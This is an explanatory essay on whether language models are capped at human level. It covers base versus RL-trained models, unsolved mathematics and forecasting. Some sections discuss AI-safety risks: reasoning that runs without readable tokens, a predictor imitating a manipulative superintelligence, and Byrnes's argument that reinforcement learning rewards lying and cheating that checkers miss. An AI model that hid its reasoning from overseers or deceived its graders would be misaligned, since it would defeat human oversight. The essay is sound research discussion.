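The researchers also estimated a time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that a model gets right half the time. It was about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, with uncertainty ranging from under 1 minute to about an hour. They think it is probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra. Earlier in 2026, the same project had used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

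The Astra estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail long tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets, and the collection has few long tasks, so an ordinary fit to the short-answer problems gave 2.5 hours with no useful upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people 2 to 96 hours and counted them all as failures. This brought the estimate down to 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets that Astra had mastered brought it down to 9 minutes.

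When a reader asked what justified the zeros, the researchers answered that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, and that it would be surprising if it could do tasks of many hours without writing anything. This is plausible, but it makes the estimate partly a judgement, though it agrees with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. The horizon is much shorter for more reliable answers. With the imaginary sets included, Astra gets 80% of problems right only if they take people about a minute and a half.

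The scores in the table don't depend on the imaginary problems. Astra improved most on several tasks where each step needs the result of the one before, but little on sudoku, which also takes many steps. Counting to 500 as filler still raised its mathematics score by another 12 points, to about 90%.

Part of the reason may be a change in design. According to Forkast, Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. A network of this kind runs its internal results through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next token, so it can take more steps than it has layers. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to measure this. The measure is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps that doesn't pass through anything people can read, such as a written token, and repeating layers makes that chain longer.

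Yudkowsky argued that prediction requires a model to do in one pass what took the writer an hour. Astra can now do some of this, which is hard to explain if a model's ability comes only from writing out reasoning copied from humans. But people can solve these problems too, so the results show that Astra is faster than people, not that it reasons more deeply.

These results also come from finished products, not base models. Hagendorff (2025), who tested how large a leap in reasoning models can make between one token and the next, argues that reinforcement learning on written reasoning teaches them to avoid large leaps and spread the work over many tokens. If so, immediate answers may understate what a network could do internally. But further training could just as well have added some of the ability to answer immediately, and the scores don't separate the two effects.

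### Asking for work that no person could write

If a network has an ability that no human author had, a user could try to elicit it by asking for a document that only someone with that ability would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this strategy in detail, with AI alignment research as its example.

Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that, unfortunately, there is no single solution. This was a good prediction, since a paper with that title probably wouldn't contain one. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from ARC, a research group that works on alignment, the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution. They point out that nobody could tell whether this was the model's best attempt.

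Another approach is to ask for research from the year 2050. But a model has never been trained on text from the future, so it may predict what someone today would write while pretending that it is 2050. GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper articles as fake when they were dated after 2022, even if it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. It was inconsistent, and could reject an article dated 2050 but accept it again with the date 2100. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training models on texts in order of date, or labelling each text with its date and web address, so that a user can specify a future date.

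If a model predicts only the present, users may be unable to elicit its superhuman ability, because when they ask for something that nobody alive could do, the model will predict that nobody did it.

The predictor may also attribute outstanding work to an AI. Hubinger and colleagues write that an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 must have been played by exceptional humans, while one in 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer. The same reasoning applies to any outstanding document. Suppose 99% of documents are by people and 1% are by AIs.

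| Quality of the document | Share of human documents this good | Share of AI documents this good | Chance that an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1% |
| Excellent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| Beyond nearly all people | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 99% |

The more a user demands, the more likely the model is to write as an AI. GPT-3.5 did something like this without any such demand. It wrote an article about the future of AI and ended by saying that "an AI writer" had written it. When the researchers asked for the author's name at the top instead, it gave "Sophia". (They note that its later training may have made it more likely to call itself an AI.)

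Hubinger and colleagues worry that the model might imitate a hostile superintelligence. When asked for a full solution to alignment, it might predict that the most likely author is a superintelligence that wants to manipulate the reader. The training text needn't contain such an AI, because the model only has to treat one as possible. The model could be dangerous in this role without being superintelligent, just as we wouldn't trust advice from a person doing their best to act like a hostile superintelligence.

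One possible way to keep the predicted author human is to describe a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, such as one where a nuclear war has destroyed the supply of computer chips but some alignment researchers have survived. But an AI that already existed could have faked the evidence for any such world. If the model assigns that a one-in-a-thousand chance, it will treat evidence for a much less likely world as a sign of the hidden AI.

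For the same reason, they warn against giving a model its own research to continue, since a year's worth of results appearing overnight looks even more suspicious. Running many short, separate projects would be safer, but that rules out long chains of research in which each result builds on the last.

They conclude that careful prompting can safely reach, at most, what some conceivable group of people could do. Beyond that, the model is almost certain to predict text written by an AI. They recommend raising the demands gradually and stopping when the work no longer improves, because going further adds risk without any benefit.

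The argument assumes a model that predicts very well and takes its prompt as evidence about the world. It raises a serious obstacle to getting superhuman work safely from a pure predictor, but it doesn't show that the work would be bad. The character that can express what the network has learned may well be an AI, and such characters have more and more real examples to draw on. Training text from after August 2026 can include the improved bound for the Riemann zeta function that an AI found, so it no longer reflects only what people can do.

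### The assistant as a selected character

Developers usually get good work from a model by training it further until it answers as a helpful assistant, rather than by relying on a clever prompt. According to Marks and colleagues, this training mainly selects and refines one of the many characters the network learned to produce from text. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the same theory, adds that human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

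Marks and colleagues describe research that found a direction in a model's internal activity separating the assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people, so later training apparently didn't have to create the assistant from nothing.

Finished models also go back to plain prediction when the text doesn't look like a chat. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation. The model continued the text as if it came from a programmer's notebook file, and included the version number of the programming language, rather than writing a poem.

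If the theory is right, developers have already brought out much of the ability that a base model doesn't show, because the assistant is a character who knows a lot and tries to answer well. That would explain why a finished model can look far more capable than its base model without having learned much more. The theory doesn't imply a limit at human level, since the assistant is an AI character and needn't be limited to what a person can do.

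The network and the character aren't entirely separate, however, because the assistant's preferences can affect text the network writes for someone else. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words, not the assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the experiment, the base model usually gave the two results about equal chances.

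Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their theory is. The possibilities range from a neutral network that runs characters who hold all the goals, to a network that has goals of its own and only plays the assistant. They didn't find that the theory had become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded the training that follows text prediction. But they expect that much more of this training could teach networks to pursue goals in ways that don't come from any character in the training text.

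## Whether reinforcement learning removes a human-level limit

Log loss pulls a model towards human level by rewarding it for matching what people wrote. Reinforcement learning scores a model on something other than this match, and nearly all models in use have now had a good deal of it. The most relevant kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is right.

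### Training on checkable answers

Developers start with problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or programming tasks with a set of tests. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its own chain of thought, and the program gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. In GRPO, a widely used version, the size of the push on answer i depends on how it did compared with the others in its group:

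$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r is the answer's score, r̄ is the group's average score and σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a push of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets a push of −0.58.

This procedure does not compare the answer with human writing. In the earlier chess example, a model that found the best move more often than its demonstrators had a higher loss, but here it would get a higher score and could keep improving until it was always right. A proof that no person has ever thought of gets the same score of 1 as the textbook proof, so in principle training no longer ties the model's ability to human ability.

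In practice the limit still applies at the start of reinforcement learning, because the model practises only on answers it writes itself, and at first it writes as text prediction taught it to. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when every answer in a group is wrong, the average is 0 and every push is 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem and writes 16 answers at a time will need about 62,500 groups, on average, to produce one success to learn from.

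According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), reinforcement learning can't teach a model to produce an output whose initial probability is exactly zero. This rules out very little, since a language model gives every token some probability, however small. The practical limit is how many answers developers can sample.

### What pass@k measures

Researchers therefore ask whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only brings out what the base model had. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

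$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Chance per try | 1 try | 16 tries | 256 tries | 1 million tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 92% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.03% | 63% |

If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 1% to 60% per try, users will notice a large improvement, but pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 tries succeeds, only goes from 92% to 100%. Most researchers would say that the model could already solve the problem and now does so reliably. If training raises the chance per try from one in a million to 1%, pass@256 goes from almost nothing to 92%, and it looks as though the model has learned something new. The two cases differ in degree, and whether an ability looks new depends on how many tries are counted, since even a program that typed at random would solve every problem with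 enough tries.

Training can also improve a model's average success rate on a single try while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many tries. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time but rarely uses the approach that worked on B, so it solves B only 0.05% of the time. Averaged over the two problems, its chance of success on one try has risen from 16% to 45%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries has fallen from nearly 100% to 56%.

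Lucky guesses make the measure less reliable in mathematics. Many of these studies use the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right answer.

### Evidence that training brings out what was there

The best-known study, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given one try at each, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did. During one training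 run, accuracy on a single try rose from 26% to 43% on the training problems, while the share solved in 256 tries steadily fell.

Guessing doesn't explain the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that the models solved, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the base model's 25 problems. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. They also found that the base model assigned the trained model's answers a high probability, similar to that of its own most likely answers, though they checked this on only two problems.

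By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, produced a model that solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries. Distillation is itself text prediction, with an AI as the demonstrator. The comparison therefore suggests that prediction can give a model new abilities that its demonstrators have, while reinforcement learning mostly makes better use of abilities the model already has.

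Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the same improvement without training. They sharpened the base model's probabilities, as lowering the temperature does, but over whole answers instead of one token at a time. This matters when a likely first step leads to many unlikely endings. Suppose 40% of a model's answers begin with step A and all continue in the same way, while 60% begin with step B and split evenly between three endings. Squaring the probabilities token by token favours B, by 0.36 to 0.16. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers favours A, by 0.16 to 0.12, because each of B's three endings has a 20% chance and so contributes only 0.04.

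Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method revises answers as it writes them. It writes part of an answer, picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything after it, and tends to keep whichever version is more probable under the base model. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation. The method uses no information about whether an answer is right. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba.

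| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpening whole answers | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On the mathematics problems, low temperature alone gave two thirds of the improvement that reinforcement learning did, and sharpening whole answers gave 87%. But the base model could already solve half of these problems on one try. Sharpening raises the probability of answers the model already considers likely, so it would help little on a problem where the model has a one-in-a-million chance of taking the right approach.

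In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they found a pattern of internal activity that makes the base model take such a step. As the base model wrote, they used the trained model's activity to decide which pattern to add wherever the two models disagreed about the next token.

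With this help, base models closed about 76% of the gap with versions trained by reinforcement learning, although the researchers intervened on only 5% to 12% of tokens. They closed 11% of the gap with distilled models. Base models given random patterns did worse than those given no help, so the particular patterns mattered.

The average combines very different results on easy and hard tests. For the largest model trained by reinforcement learning, which has 32 billion parameters, the help closed 94% of the gap on school arithmetic but only 60% and 49% on two sets of competition problems. The trained model also chose the kind of step each time. Knowing when to check a result or give up on an approach is a large part of being good at mathematics, so a base model that needs a trained model to decide this lacks an important skill.

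In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity detected planted mistakes equally well at every stage, which suggests that the training didn't change how the model represents errors. Unlike in Yue and colleagues' study, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%. But this rise amounts to three of the 128 problems tested, and a model that starts at 94.5% has little room to show a new ability.

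### Evidence that training adds ability

A better test begins with problems the model can't solve. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language based on a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured marks on their tapes. The language had never appeared in any training text. A 4-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions failed all 128 tries at each of 100 problems of one type. A model with an average success rate of 1 in 4,000 would have had only a 4% chance of failing every time.

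Ordinary pass-or-fail training produced no improvement, as the formula for GRPO predicts. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of tests that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to pass-or-fail scoring, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, and then it suddenly learned to solve nearly every problem, though no person had shown it a solution.

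Reinforcement learning can take a model from no measurable ability to mastery, but it needed a score that recognised progress before complete success. Programming tests supply such a score, while most open questions don't. The new skills also had limits. Models trained to simulate a ball bouncing in a rotating box coped fairly well with smaller boxes and new combinations of moving parts, but mostly failed when a problem required a different idea, such as recognising that certain starting positions make the ball repeat its path exactly.

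Other evidence comes from ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for longer than usual. According to Sun and colleagues, this extended what a model could solve on letter-grid puzzles, where the base model had done badly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that ProRL also found lasting gains on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but plateaus on others.

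Several researchers have asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it learned separately. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested this with biographies of made-up people. Some questions required the model to combine a fact from memory with one from a text in the prompt. For example, the prompt might name a newspaper's new editor, and the question might ask for the job of the editor's business partner, whom the model had learned about earlier.

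One model was trained on worked examples of questions that combine recalled facts with facts from a prompt. It got 90% right when the chain of relations was familiar, but only 18% when the chain included a relation that none of the training questions had used. A second model was trained to recall facts and to read facts from a prompt, but never to do both together, and it got 35% and 24% respectively. Reinforcement learning on the combined questions then improved the second model greatly and the first hardly at all, and the second ended up clearly better on unfamiliar relations. Models trained on only one of the two skills did not reach that level.

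Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar in a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve games with more numbers than they had practised on and build expressions of a shape they had never practised.

In other experiments, models did not learn to combine skills in new ways. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, often to above 69% accuracy on each, and found that they usually couldn't solve problems that needed both. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training a model to organise data along one dimension didn't help it much to organise data along several, which required an operation it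 hadn't practised.

*Select and Improve* (2026) shows that the success of reinforcement learning may depend heavily on a few examples. Models learned to solve chains of three to five algebra problems through reinforcement learning if they had already seen worked chains of two. Without those examples, the models did not improve, even though they could do each part. This conflicts with a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which models learned to combine skills they already had. That experiment used 24 fixed operations on strings of characters, according to *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026).

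### The dispute in 2026

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for much of this disagreement. They first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on the common digits made the network more reliable on those but narrowed the range of what it could recognise. Reinforcement learning on the rare digits widened that range at first, but then the network began to forget the common ones and its range shrank again. A network that began reinforcement learning from random weights didn't lose range in this way.

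Their experiments with language models suggest the same thing. On a familiar subject such as school mathematics, a model may learn to solve some hard problems but lose the ability to solve some easier ones, so the total number solved doesn't show the gain. On unfamiliar puzzles it has little to forget, so the total rises. Yue and colleagues mostly tested familiar subjects, while Sun and colleagues made up an unfamiliar one, so both may be right about what they measured.

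*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems during ordinary reinforcement learning. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. Part of the apparent gain can be due to chance. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 tries, and then a 23% chance of being solved in the next 256, even if the model hasn't changed. To measure the gain from training, researchers have to give the base model a second set of tries too.

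Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 tries by 0.5 percentage points, averaged over five models. They then tried a method that raised it by 9.8 points over the starting models. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it on worked solutions to 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning. A teacher supplied the solutions, so some of the new ability may have come from the teacher. But 60 worked solutions are very few, so most of the gain must have come from the model's own practice.

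Meanwhile, base models have improved. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that two other recent base models can solve difficult tasks without being shown examples, although they succeed infrequently. It also says that repeated sampling is most informative after a "reasoning stage". If base models are now trained on worked reasoning, perhaps some of it written by other AI systems, their abilities are no longer a reliable measure of what predicting human text can teach.

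Either outcome of this dispute is a problem for anyone who expects a human-level limit. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already had, then any superhuman reasoning in the finished model came from text prediction, which is close to what Yudkowsky's side expects. If reinforcement learning adds ability, base models may well stay at or below human level, but the limit no longer applies to the systems people use.

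The experiments don't show which of these is true for superhuman ability, because people had already solved every problem in them or could easily have done so. They also used fairly small models. Even if a base model has latent skill at the level of a school competition, it may not have a latent skill that no mathematician has.

### Mathematics that nobody had written

By 2026, AI systems were solving problems that people had not solved. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

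A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Fable, appeared in July. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map satisfies a certain condition on its derivatives, another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that anyone can verify the counterexample very quickly, but that a brute-force search would almost certainly not have found it.

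These results rule out a human-level limit on fully trained systems in mathematics, at least for single problems. No text contained the answers. A model that only predicted what mathematicians would write about unit distances would probably have produced text supporting Erdős's conjecture, since most of them believed it.

They don't show that text prediction alone can do this. Fable had further training after text prediction, and OpenAI's internal model very probably did too. The number of attempts also matters. A system with a one-in-a-million chance per try has a 63% chance of at least one success in a million tries, and a program can pick out the success if answers are easy to check, as a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is. Tao's remark about brute force implies that the tries were far better than random, but not that any single try was likely to work.

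To tell whether an ability came from prediction or from reinforcement learning, someone would have to give the base model the same problem, number of attempts and help with checking them as the reinforcement-trained model. If the base model succeeded about as often, the ability would have come from prediction. Outsiders can't run this test on OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading systems because neither company releases their weights.

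### Forecasting

AI systems have also become much better at forecasting. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, reports that an AI came third, behind two humans, in the spring 2026 round of the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions open to people and machines. As of July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer round.

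AI systems then took the top two places in the tournament, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Winning with so few questions takes luck as well as skill, so a comparison of teams is more reliable. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson of Metaculus reports that ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The lead had been about 20 points in spring 2025.

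Machines have caught up with the best human forecasters but haven't clearly passed them. Two AI researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had predicted something like this. They argued that trained people are already close to the best possible performance at forecasting political events, because so much depends on chance. A tie fits their view, but it would also occur if machines were still improving and happened to reach the human level this year. If machines are well ahead by the end of 2027, that will show Kapoor and Narayanan were wrong.

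Like the mathematics, these results are weak evidence about base models, because the contestants are mostly finished models such as ChatGPT or Claude inside software that guides them through a research process. In the essay's example, one was asked for the chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040. It started several copies of itself, cited 212 sources and answered 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. Metaculus estimated in late 2025 that such software improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Much of the forecasters' skill therefore comes from looking things up, which a text predictor can't do during training.

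### Limited imitators or dangerous goal-seekers

Byrnes thinks language models will either stay limited because they imitate, or go further by choosing actions for their consequences and become ruthless by default. This view depends on the claim that today's models get their abilities from imitation. In support of that claim, a footnote to *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* cites the three 2025 studies by Yue, Karan, Venhoff and their co-authors.

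Those studies are weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only models with at most 32 billion parameters and problems that people had already solved. The work on invented programming languages also shows that the same kind of training can produce skills that were not detectable in the model beforehand. One reader objected that developers keep increasing the share of reinforcement learning in training, so existing evidence may soon stop being relevant.

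The mathematical results are further evidence against the first future, as was the improved bound for the zeta function. Even if they go only one step beyond the textbooks, "limited imitator" poorly describes a system that can settle questions that generations of mathematicians failed to answer. Such a system could change the world, or do great harm, even if it never invented a new field of science.

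Whether the second future has arrived depends on how reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour. According to *Foom & Doom 2*, text prediction produces a mixture of behaviour that is mostly decent when it is coherent, because decent behaviour in human writing seldom turns into betrayal when circumstances change. Training on checkable answers then selects whatever succeeds, including lying and cheating that the checker misses. Byrnes describes this as an exchange rate between competence gained and trustworthiness lost. Better checkers would reduce the loss for a given gain, but Byrnes doesn't know whether it could fall to zero.

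A model can get most of its habits from human text and some of its skill from reinforcement learning, and the proportions can change gradually. Venhoff and colleagues' results appear to show such a mixture, in which the base model already knew the steps and the trained model was better at choosing when to take them.

What the training rewards also matters. A program that ruthlessly pursues a valid proof is dangerous only if it can affect something besides the proof, and Byrnes does not object to ruthless programs playing chess or designing chips. The systems that proved theorems in 2026 could have become skilled by learning to choose steps for their consequences within mathematics, while still treating people much as the characters in their training text do. Byrnes's warning applies more strongly to training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, where deceiving someone can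 be the quickest way to a high score.
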